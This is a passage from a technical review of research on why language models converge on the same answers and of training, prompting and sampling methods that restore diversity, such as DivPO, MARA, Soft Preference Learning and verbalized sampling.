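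The researchers also produced this agreement without further training. When they asked base models to complete a sentence about time, the comparisons varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge.

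This is good evidence that post-training did not create the favourites, but weaker evidence that they come from human writing, because recent pretraining data contains text written by chatbots. A cheerful opening may lead a base model to imitate chatbots. Fortier and colleagues examined the pretraining data only in a preliminary analysis, in which word frequency alone did not predict the favourites.

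Parikh's results support the same conclusion. Among the answers models gave in each category, their usual answer was also the most common word in the language in only 14 of 96 categories. Potato is a more common word than carrot, but models nearly always name carrot when asked for a vegetable. If models chose among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the usual answer would make up 12% of responses on average, but it made up 63%. When Parikh gave base models a short list of popular answers, they already ranked the usual one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Pretraining therefore seems to teach models which answer is typical of a category, as well as which words are common.

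#### Shared data from other models

The word "serendipity" probably has a different origin. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts at picking a word. After SFT, it was the model's most common choice, at 14%. DPO then reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so the preference stage moved the model away from the answer that other models favour. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but in the examples of tool use, an artificial random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. A habit could plausibly pass from one model to another this way, but Parikh did not check by retraining the model without those examples.

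Related models also share unusual answers. For 56 of the 93 models that had a relative in the study, the model with the most similar rare answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected if being related made no difference. Families share pretraining data, post-training data and methods, so this result doesn't identify which of these is responsible.

#### Different training on the same base

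A comparison of two versions of DeepSeek V3 comes closer to separating the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Both versions come from the same pretraining run, but the later one had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Its answers were much more unusual, at 3.23 bits compared with 1.61 for the earlier version, and the two versions' most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the difference in unusualness arose because the later version spread its answers more widely. Later training can therefore make a model's answers less conventional.

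West and Potts also kept the base model the same and found that post-training made it more predictable. The essay experiment is consistent with both results, because people who wrote with a base model did not produce significantly more similar essays. A base model may be strongly biased toward certain outputs but rarely produce them until something makes it answer like an assistant.

#### Similar safety rules

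Safety rules probably do not explain why models agree on trees, vegetables and metaphors for time, where no answer is risky. They could matter more for advice and contested questions, where developers may want their models to be cautious in similar ways. The studies of released models discussed here did not vary the rules, so they do not test this. A test would require training the same base model under different rules and comparing its answers on both kinds of question.

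## Training methods that protect rare good answers

If a model's prior suppresses good but improbable answers, training that rewards those answers should bring them back. Several research groups have built such training, mostly to make models more useful for creative writing or scientific search. Their results also show what kind of answers the prior was suppressing. If the training restores variety without lowering quality, the suppressed answers included good ones, but if quality falls as variety rises, they were mostly bad.

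None of these groups started from a model trained with WPO or a likelihood filter. They compared their methods with ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning, so their results concern the prior's influence in standard training. Random text is varied but useless, so each method needs some way to tell a rare good answer from a rare bad one.

### Rare winners and common losers

When developers run DPO on a model's own answers, they often pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only this choice. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair as follows:

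1. Sample many answers from the model (100 per prompt in the story experiments) and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the answers with scores near the top of the range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A threshold, ρ, sets how far each pool reaches, as a share of the range.
3. Take the rarest answer in the top pool as the winner and the most common answer in the bottom pool as the loser, and train on the pair with the usual DPO loss.

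An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that few of the other answers use, or if another language model picks it as the most different.

Suppose a model writes five coffee jokes. The mugging joke scores 8 out of 10, the espresso pun 7.5 and the gap year joke 7. A dull joke that the model tells often scores 2, and a garbled one that it hardly ever writes scores 1. The scores span 7 points, so with ρ at 20%, the top pool holds the jokes within 1.4 points of the highest score and the bottom pool holds those within 1.4 points of the lowest. The three good jokes go in the top pool and the two bad ones in the bottom pool. The usual method would pair the mugging joke with the garbled one, which would teach the model to prefer a joke it already tells to one it hardly ever writes. DivPO instead pairs the gap year joke, the rarest in the top pool, with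 the dull one, the more common of the two in the bottom pool.

The method relies on a reward model to identify good answers, and that model may itself give familiar text higher scores. If it wrongly gives the gap year joke a 2, the joke lands in the bottom pool, but the pools limit the harm because DivPO picks the most common answer there as the loser. The joke isn't rewarded either, so DivPO can only bring back the kinds of unusual answer that the reward model already scores highly.

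In the first experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Every answer in the right format earned the same reward. Before training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model and measured the share of valid answers with different values, averaged over the three attributes. The share was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO with freshly sampled answers and 54% after the matching version of DivPO. DivPO also raised the share of answers in the right format from 46% to 99.8%. It increased variety with no visible loss of quality, but quality in this task means little more than correct formatting.

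In a harder test, the models had to give five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's answers had a 74.6% more varied vocabulary than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen answers from the DPO model used 31 different words, and "witness" appeared eleven times. Sixteen from the DivPO model used 58 different words and had the same average reward.

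The original Llama model then wrote a paragraph-long story from each model's keywords. The table shows the number of different words in sixteen stories with the same title, and the stories' average reward.

| Source of the keywords | Different words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
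| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

With ρ at 10%, DivPO recovered half of the vocabulary that DPO had lost and kept about half of DPO's reward gain, roughly what moving halfway back to the original model would achieve. Every further gain in variety lowered the reward, though at first only slightly. The same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the results, so a drop in score may partly reflect that model's bias toward familiar text.

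These measures only count words. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a separate test of DivPO that measured meaning, using another model, Qwen3-8B. With the model's reasoning turned off, the embedding distance between answers to the same open-ended request rose from 0.13 to 0.27, and average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. With reasoning turned on, the distance rose only from 0.14 to 0.20, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. DivPO can therefore restore variety of meaning, but its effect on accuracy depended on whether reasoning was on.

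### Removing the prior's advantage among good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the reward instead of the pairs. It is likelihood weighting with the sign reversed. A typicality bias adds α log π_ref(y) to an answer's reward, whereas MARA subtracts β log π_ref(y), and does so only for answers whose reward is above a threshold. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

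R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. For every good answer, the term π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β) in the earlier formula for the best policy now equals π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β), so all good answers become equally common. Above the threshold, α is −β and the sharpening exponent is 0.

Suppose three good jokes have a reward of 1 and prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, MARA raises the second joke's reward to 1.07 and the third's to 1.18. These small bonuses are enough to make the three jokes equally common. A garbled joke with a reward of 0 gets no bonus, however improbable it is.

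MARA gives every answer that passes the threshold the anchor's reward in place of its own, so a barely acceptable joke becomes as common as the best one. The bonus also depends on the likelihood of the whole answer, which tends to fall with length, so MARA favours longer ones among good answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The exact solution of the objective would keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so something during training must have pushed these runs away from that ratio. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often, and the model still learned the required format.

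The test on open-ended chat was less successful. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, with and without MARA. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, since no fixed score marks an answer as good. MARA (reverse) uses the standard KL penalty, and MARA (forward) swaps the two distributions in that penalty.

| | Reward, training scorer | Reward, separate scorer | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
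|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA (reverse) | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA (forward) | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Quality did not decline, and it improved according to a reward model not used in training. But variety of meaning remained lower than before training in both versions. Only the forward version showed a clear increase in the number of distinct answers, and even that increase is somewhat uncertain, given standard errors of about 0.25.

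A likely reason is that the reference model's probability depends on every word of an answer, so a familiar idea in unusual words gets the bonus as easily as an unusual idea. GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they used MARA to design drug molecules. In one task, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose by 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many broadly different structures they covered did not improve.

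### Dividing the reward by popularity

The runs that settled on the number 2 fit an argument by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They trace collapse to expected reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. In their simplified setting, the model picks a finished answer directly and has one adjustable number per answer. Each training step moves these numbers in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of A and B then changes at the rate

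p(A) · [r(A) − r̄] − p(B) · [r(B) − r̄]

Here p is the policy's current probability of an answer and r̄ is the average reward of the policy's answers. If A and B are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains probability faster because its p is larger, and each gain speeds up the next. GRPO favoured common solution methods in much the same way.

The effect can be large even when the good answers earn equal rewards. Suppose a model gives one good answer 40% of the time, another good answer 20% of the time and a bad answer 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for each good answer and 0 for the bad one. If training follows the formula until the bad answer falls to 1%, the first good answer becomes about eight times as common as the second, up from twice as common at the start.

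Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call the collapse inevitable. If all of a model's answers are equally good, none beats the average, and the formula predicts no change. A KL penalty also changes the target, so that the best policy keeps tied answers at their prior ratio. The researchers reply that the penalty only counteracts the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. That is fair for the very small penalty weights (β) in common use, but if tuning matters, collapse depends on how developers train a model and does not follow from expected reward alone.

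Inverse probability scaling divides an answer's reward by the probability that the policy assigns to it. In practice, the method samples a group of answers and divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that has the same outcome. Suppose 12 of 16 samples reach correct answer A and 4 reach correct answer B. Each A then gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the two outcomes get the same total reward. The group's average reward is 2, so GRPO makes A less likely and B more likely until the two are equally likely.

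Like the unlikeliness reward for correct solutions, the scaling gives rare successes more credit. But it counts outcomes instead of computing the likelihood of the text, so a familiar answer in unusual words gets no extra credit. This only works if there is a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is simple for numerical answers but much harder for jokes.

With this change, each answer's share of the outputs ends up proportional to its reward. Jokes with rewards of 8, 8 and 4 would get 40%, 40% and 20% of the outputs. The shares also depend on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding 10 to each reward changes them to 36%, 36% and 28%. A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so the method suits rewards from checkable tasks better than rewards learned from preferences.

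Sinha and colleagues ran their main language-model test on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, all known in advance. Compared with plain GRPO, the scaled version raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% for cause-and-effect diagrams, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules. Nonsense answers cannot raise this score. These are the largest gains of any method here, and they come from tasks where a program can reliably separate rare good answers from rare bad ones.

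However, the gains depend on the settings. Rare outcomes can produce very large rewards, so the method caps the correction. With the same cap, the model found 44% of the valid diagrams with groups of 16, but only 26% with groups of 32. With groups of 4 it found 18%, hardly more than plain GRPO, because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an outcome is.

The results on drug design are harder to trust. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, the standard method found about one good molecule, while inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues report that, on a task of the same name, the standard method found its first 100 in only 1,427 evaluations. The two groups must have used different settings, and the first comparison may overstate the new method's advantage.

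### Separating variety from the pull of the prior

All three methods so far look for individual answers that are rare and good. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, instead change the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It can be split into two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, measures how improbable the reference model finds the policy's answers. Subtracting the KL penalty therefore rewards variety and punishes departures from the prior, with the same weight β on both. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a weight of its own, written η here because α already stands for the typicality bonus:

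maximise E[r(y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η). When η equals β, this is the standard solution. A larger η raises that solution to the power β/η, which flattens the whole distribution. A version that trains directly on preference pairs needs only a small change to the DPO loss.

Model A from the earlier example tells the mugging joke 91% of the time and each of the three others 3% of the time. Setting η to 2β replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The mugging joke falls to 65%, the others rise to 12% each, and the effective number of jokes rises from 1.5 to 2.8. But a garbled joke that the model told 0.01% of the time would rise to about 0.7%. The method uses no quality threshold, which avoids the risk of a biased one but also makes rare bad answers more likely.

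The formula suggests how much extra entropy would offset a typicality bias. If raters add α log π_ref to the reward, the exponent on the prior becomes (β + α)/η. Setting η to α + β returns it to 1, so equally good answers keep their prior ratio. Slocum and colleagues do not draw this connection. The correction also weakens the effect of real differences in quality, because the reward is now multiplied by 1/η instead of 1/β. When α and β are both 0.1, a true reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 150 instead of 22,000.

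Slocum and colleagues are concerned with opinions as well as jokes. If 80% of raters prefer one of two initially equally likely answers, and β is 0.1, standard training makes the model give that answer 99.9999% of the time. Setting η to 1 lowers this to 80%. The preference matching of Xiao and colleagues uses the same objective with η at 1 but no pull towards the prior, which led their model to write unnatural text. Keeping a small β guards against that.

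#### The cost in quality

Soft Preference Learning flattens the model's distribution over whole answers, which in principle keeps the best answers the most likely. Raising the sampling temperature instead flattens the distribution one token at a time, and this soon produces nonsense because a single bad word can make the rest of an answer incoherent.

When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained Mistral model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, several were about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With the new method and η set to 2β, the doctors had different names and different relatives. Some loss of quality is still visible, since one of the two stories printed in the paper has three sentences instead of two and mentions a character called Brenden without explanation.

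The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations. It did better than newer sampling rules, which exclude improbable tokens, in six of the nine. Even with Soft Preference Learning, adding enough variety eventually lowered quality.

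Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the votes may be part of the reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used in the study, and much of this disagreement is probably random. Exaggerating the majority view then removes some of the error, as taking a majority vote would. This is a point in favour of sharpening, which the researchers set out to reduce. Their method restores the effects of careless votes along with those of real differences in taste.

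### When only one answer is right

On mathematics problems with a single solution, Slocum and colleagues found that plain DPO did best when the problems were easy or medium, but Soft Preference Learning did better on hard problems when the model had many attempts. Given 128 tries at the hardest grade-school problems, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than the DPO model, and it needed only 84 tries to match what the DPO model achieved with 128. The DPO model wasted many of its attempts, since 30% to 40% of its solutions repeated earlier ones.

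Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, found the same advantage when a program searches through a model's candidate answers. Their method has the model write several answers in one go and rewards the set for covering different strengths, such as passing different tests of a computer program. Across four tasks, the best answer in the pool was at least as good as with the strongest conventional training, and the lead grew with the number of candidates. This held even when the researchers judged the answers by the same score the conventional training had maximised. Variety can help to find one right answer if something can recognise it, but a user who takes the first reply doesn't benefit.

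### Tags, roles and human data

In the stage audits, SFT often removed more variety than preference training did. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss during SFT. The researchers pretrain a model on documents that begin with short tags for topic, place, people and so on, so it learns to write tags before text. During SFT the model learns to follow the tags, but training skips the tag tokens, much as outcome masking skips the final answer. When asked for a story, the model first picks its own tags, such as Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and then writes a story to fit them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model, with almost the same average accuracy on standard benchmarks (62.3% compared with 62.4%). Most of the loss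 of variety in these stories was therefore unnecessary for accuracy. The method requires new pretraining, because adding tags only during SFT recovered much less variety, and the researchers did not test whether the variety survives later preference training.

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MODA, a method that trains one model to answer under six numbered roles ("You are role 3"). Each answer earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if it scores above a threshold set by the original model's answers to the same prompt. Users can leave out the role when a question has one right answer. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, embedding distance on open-ended requests rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When the training rewarded only diversity, accuracy under the roles collapsed, which confirms that a bonus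 for rarity needs a quality check. Even with the check, the quality score of the version with reasoning fell from 4.9 to 3.4 on the prompts of *NoveltyBench*, while distance tripled. The method can also introduce new repetition. When asked for a book that often appears on best-book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books under the six roles, but four had "night" in the title.

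A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers do. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are too varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on more than about 3,000 real survey answers, all four stayed within 10% of 1. On programming problems, the paper measured how similar two programs are in structure. Two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and SFT on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. As in Olmo 3, SFT on broad enough examples can widen a model's range. SFT on too little data can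 narrow it, however. One model that started close to the human level on a survey of Americans rose to a ratio of 2.2 early in training before it recovered.

This approach needs no reward for rarity, but it needs a sample of real human answers, and few open-ended requests have one. A model can also match the human ratio without matching human answers, since models A and B from the earlier example repeat themselves equally often.

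## Whether prompting and sampling recover lost variety

A user who gets the mugging joke five times in a row can't tell whether the model has lost the other jokes or just rarely tells them. A different request or way of sampling might be enough to recover jokes that training has only made improbable, but only more training can bring back jokes it has erased. A sharpening exponent above 1 makes rare answers rarer but never reduces a probability to zero, so in theory the other jokes should still be there.

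### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy for the typicality bias they had measured in preference data. It leaves the model unchanged and works as follows:

1. Ask for several answers instead of one, usually five, with a probability beside each.
2. Draw one answer from the list, using the stated probabilities as weights, or keep the whole list if the task needs many answers.
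3. Repeat the request to get more. Asking for many answers at once lowers their quality.

A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. Lower thresholds generally made the answers more varied.

To explain why this should work, the researchers imagine a completely collapsed model that always gives its most likely output. It answers a request for one joke with the most likely joke. If it is asked for five jokes, it gives the most likely list of five, and picking from that list at random makes all five equally common. If it is asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives the most likely list of jokes and probabilities. Sampling from that list using those probabilities could reproduce the base model's whole distribution, provided the list is long enough and the probabilities are right.

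This argument shows that a request for a distribution can recover the lost information if the model states accurate probabilities. It gives no reason to expect more variety than from a plain list. Choosing among five different jokes with equal probability gives the most variety, and any other weights lower the effective number of jokes. If asking for probabilities increases variety, it must be because the model then writes different jokes.

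The theory predicts a closer match to the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models to name US states and comparing the answers with an estimate of how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web distribution was 0.54 with direct requests, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet gave similar results. However, the models may simply have learned that people write about California more often than Wyoming. The researchers call the test a toy task.

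### How much variety it brings back

In the main experiment, a range of models wrote 30 answers to each creative-writing prompt. The table shows the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
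| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Basic verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests, but asking for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. When human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the averages were 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. According to an AI judge, quality fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by about three for stories.

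The extra variety was also useful for training. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's average accuracy on three tests was 27.2% before training. Accuracy fell to 26.1% after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 30.5% with problems from lists and to 32.7% with problems from verbalized sampling.

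Zhang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to compare verbalized sampling with a base model. With direct requests, the diversity score was 22.5 for the base model and only 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the score after DPO to about 15, two thirds of the base model's level. This recovered a little over half of the 17 points lost.

The researchers also report larger gains for more capable models, based on two large models and two small ones. For poems with the basic prompt, only the Gemini pair fits this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini (4.6 compared with 6.4). The pattern is clearer when the models reasoned first, because both large models gained more than twice as much as the small ones.

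Verbalized sampling can also help small models. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Diversity rose by 11 to 15 points on two story-writing benchmarks, and quality also rose. They did not compare it with asking for a list without probabilities, so their results don't show whether the probabilities helped.

### Whether the probabilities matter

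Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, made that comparison with Llama 8B and GPT-4o. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the quality scores of all the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The models produced up to 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended prompts. When asked to list every answer they could think of, Llama reached a coverage of 26.1% and GPT-4o 24.8%. Adding a request for probabilities lowered coverage to 23.8% for Llama and 19.6% for GPT-4o.

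Asking for probabilities helped slightly when the instructions followed the original verbalized sampling prompt, but lowered coverage with the other wording. With the original prompt's wording, coverage was 25.5% for Llama and 17.5% for GPT-4o, compared with 24.6% and 16.9% for similar instructions that did not ask for probabilities. For GPT-4o, the wording made a larger difference than the request for probabilities.

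The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Zhang and colleagues mostly used newer models, asked for five answers at a time and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible and gave no credit for answers that a classifier judged equivalent. Both found that models give more varied answers when asked for several at once. It is much less certain that having the models state probabilities adds further variety.

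Liu and colleagues also measured how listing affects variety and quality, using 18 open models and a larger set of real user requests. When a model gave its answers one at a time, 50 answers contained about 14 distinct ones on average. When it listed as many as it could, they contained about 28, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Later answers in a list tended to be worse. In a related test, listed answers were also about a third as long as single ones. A list of short suggestions is therefore better evidence that a model can still produce many ideas than that it can still write many good stories.

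### What raising the temperature does

The usual way to make sampling more random is to raise the temperature, T. The sampler raises each next token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, which makes them more even, while a temperature of 0.5 squares them. This is the same operation as the sharpening exponent, applied to one token at a time, so raising the temperature might seem the natural way to undo sharpening.

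Raising the temperature fails because there are so many bad tokens. Suppose that one good token has a probability of 90%, ten other good tokens share 9%, and 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the top token falls to 39% and the other good tokens rise to 18%, but the bad tokens together rise to 42%, though each is still very unlikely. If every token in an answer carried this risk, only about one ten-token answer in 250 would avoid a bad token.

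In what Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a failure of shape calibration, a model gives a few good tokens nearly all the probability and leaves the other good ones in a long tail full of bad ones. Samplers often cut off the tail, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely tokens. But no cutoff cleanly separates good tokens from bad ones, as the researchers' story experiment showed. They call this a failure of order calibration.

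The loss of good tokens to a cutoff compounds over the length of an answer. If a cutoff removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten points, only 11% of the good answers remain reachable. The researchers prove that if such mixed rankings occur at many points, any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must lose most good answers to exclude nearly all bad ones.

Their experiments also show that good alternatives remain in the model's distribution after training. For the first two tokens of an answer, they allowed only tokens that a judge had found could lead to valid text. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. When asked for a US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the tokens that could begin or continue a state's name above all others. A sampler given the number of such tokens could make the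 model name all fifty states about equally often without naming anything else.

The theorem applies to sampling from a fixed prompt and doesn't limit what a different prompt can do. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test requests for several answers. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) points out that when a model writes a list, its earlier answers are part of its context, so it can avoid repeating them. After the mugging joke, the espresso pun may become the most likely next joke. The sampler could then produce it without drawing from the low-probability tail, which is full of nonsense.

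Prompting and temperature changes can also work together. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that verbalized sampling balanced quality and diversity better than direct requests or requests for lists. But some users can't adjust the temperature. *Gacha Decoding* left out high-temperature methods for commercial models because their interfaces don't allow temperature changes while the model is reasoning.

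### Whether the loss can be repaired without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the lost variety on their own. They base this on a test of Olmo 3 without reasoning, in which they repeated each request at a temperature of 0.6. That temperature itself reduces variety, because it raises each token's probability to the power of 1.67 before renormalizing. They also never asked for several answers in one reply. The test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that turning off reasoning and repeating the request is not enough.

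The Tülu 3 result shows that a prompt can recover much, but not all, of the variety lost in SFT and DPO. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) suggests that some of the rest is easier to recover by changing the model's weights than by prompting. Its method puts some of the base model's layers back into the trained model. In three model families, this gave more diverse answers to questions with many correct answers than verbalized sampling alone did, and precision stayed high.

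Training on varied examples can also work better than prompting. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their two small models on deliberately varied stories while adding random noise to the models' internal representations of certain input tokens. With fresh noise for each answer, the models wrote stories about as diverse as those from verbalized sampling, with quality scores 6 to 9 points higher. Some of this advantage probably came from the training stories themselves, because ordinary SFT also raised quality.

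For short creative requests, training seems to have hidden most of the missing answers rather than erased them. The evidence is weaker for long answers and for contested questions. For example, after Dierking and colleagues gave models one-sided training, some could not give the opposing view on request until they were trained further. None of these studies tested a model known to have been trained with likelihood weighting or with a filter that drops surprising votes, so it is unknown whether prompts would work as well on such models.

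### When users ask only once

Most people ask once and read one answer, so they won't see answers that the model gives only when asked for more, and many won't know to ask. Different users who ask for five jokes may get much the same five. Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it would only restore the base model's distribution, in which an unusual joke may still be rare.

A developer could apply the method by having the model write five answers and showing the user only one. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they simulated people deciding how much to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one. The simulated donations were closer to real people's than those produced by direct requests, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations. But writing five answers to show one takes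 more time and computing, which matters for a service that has to reply quickly.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) tries to remove this drawback by training models so that their single answers follow the distributions they state. The training reduced the mismatch between answers and stated distributions on kinds of distribution it had not included, and 77% of the typical improvement remained when the prompt no longer listed the possible outcomes. But in an earlier test on one unfamiliar kind of distribution, the mismatch hardly changed and the share of valid answers fell from 64% to 40%. These tasks also have known probabilities, unlike requests for jokes and stories.

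## Evaluations that would detect narrowing caused by the prior

Developers usually judge a preference-trained model by its win rate, or by how often it ranks the preferred answer first in pairs it has not seen. Both figures can improve while the model stops producing some good answers. A win rate, like any score given to one answer at a time, does not fall when good answers become more alike. Ranking accuracy is measured on existing answers, so it does not depend on what the model writes.

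### High ranking accuracy and broken text

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *ECHO*. They trained Llama 2 to rank sets of four responses to driving situations by the severity of their consequences. On 600 unseen sets, the model picked the best response 99.5% of the time, but when it wrote its own responses, 96% degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed similarly.

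The collapse results from how a ranking loss works. Before choosing each token, a model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which its final layer turns into a score for every token. Training shifted the hidden states in the same direction at every position, in preferred and rejected answers alike. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a shift that lowers both by nearly the same amount hardly affects it. But the shift also raises the score of one particular token, and once that score exceeds those of the words the model would normally choose, the model keeps producing that token. When the researchers added the shift to a copy of the base model that had not been through preference training, the copy collapsed too.

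In 17 runs on UltraFeedback with different losses and settings, the runs that ranked answers more accurately tended to write worse ones. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with how often an outside reward model preferred a run's answers to the base model's, and the correlation was −0.79 using a second reward model. Ordinary DPO didn't collapse and won about two thirds of its comparisons with the base model. The loss that led to collapse keeps pushing two answers apart long after the right one is ahead, whereas DPO stops much sooner. WPO uses DPO's loss, so it probably avoids this failure. The model also collapsed onto a token that the base model almost never used, so its output became less conventional. The study is therefore a reason to distrust ranking accuracy, but it isn't evidence about likelihood weighting.

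### Different wording, same approach

Measures of variety can also mislead. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories can become more varied in wording while their meanings converge, which suggests measuring meaning instead. But embedding distance, which is meant to do this, can misjudge differences in approach. Lee and colleagues asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems used the same approach, then compared the answers with two common measures, one based on wording and one on embeddings. Both measures sometimes gave a higher diversity score to two versions of one method than to two different methods.

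One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, such as the restated problem and the format of the answer. In the typical problem, about 61% of the words overlapped. The other reason is that light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach look less similar than two with different approaches. The measures could distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three.

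This matters for training because some methods reward the measure itself. One gives a bonus for varied text. Textual variety rose during training, but 80.6% of the increase came from solutions that shared an approach. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus had 1.52 approaches per sixteen correct solutions, fewer than the 1.79 it had when trained without it.

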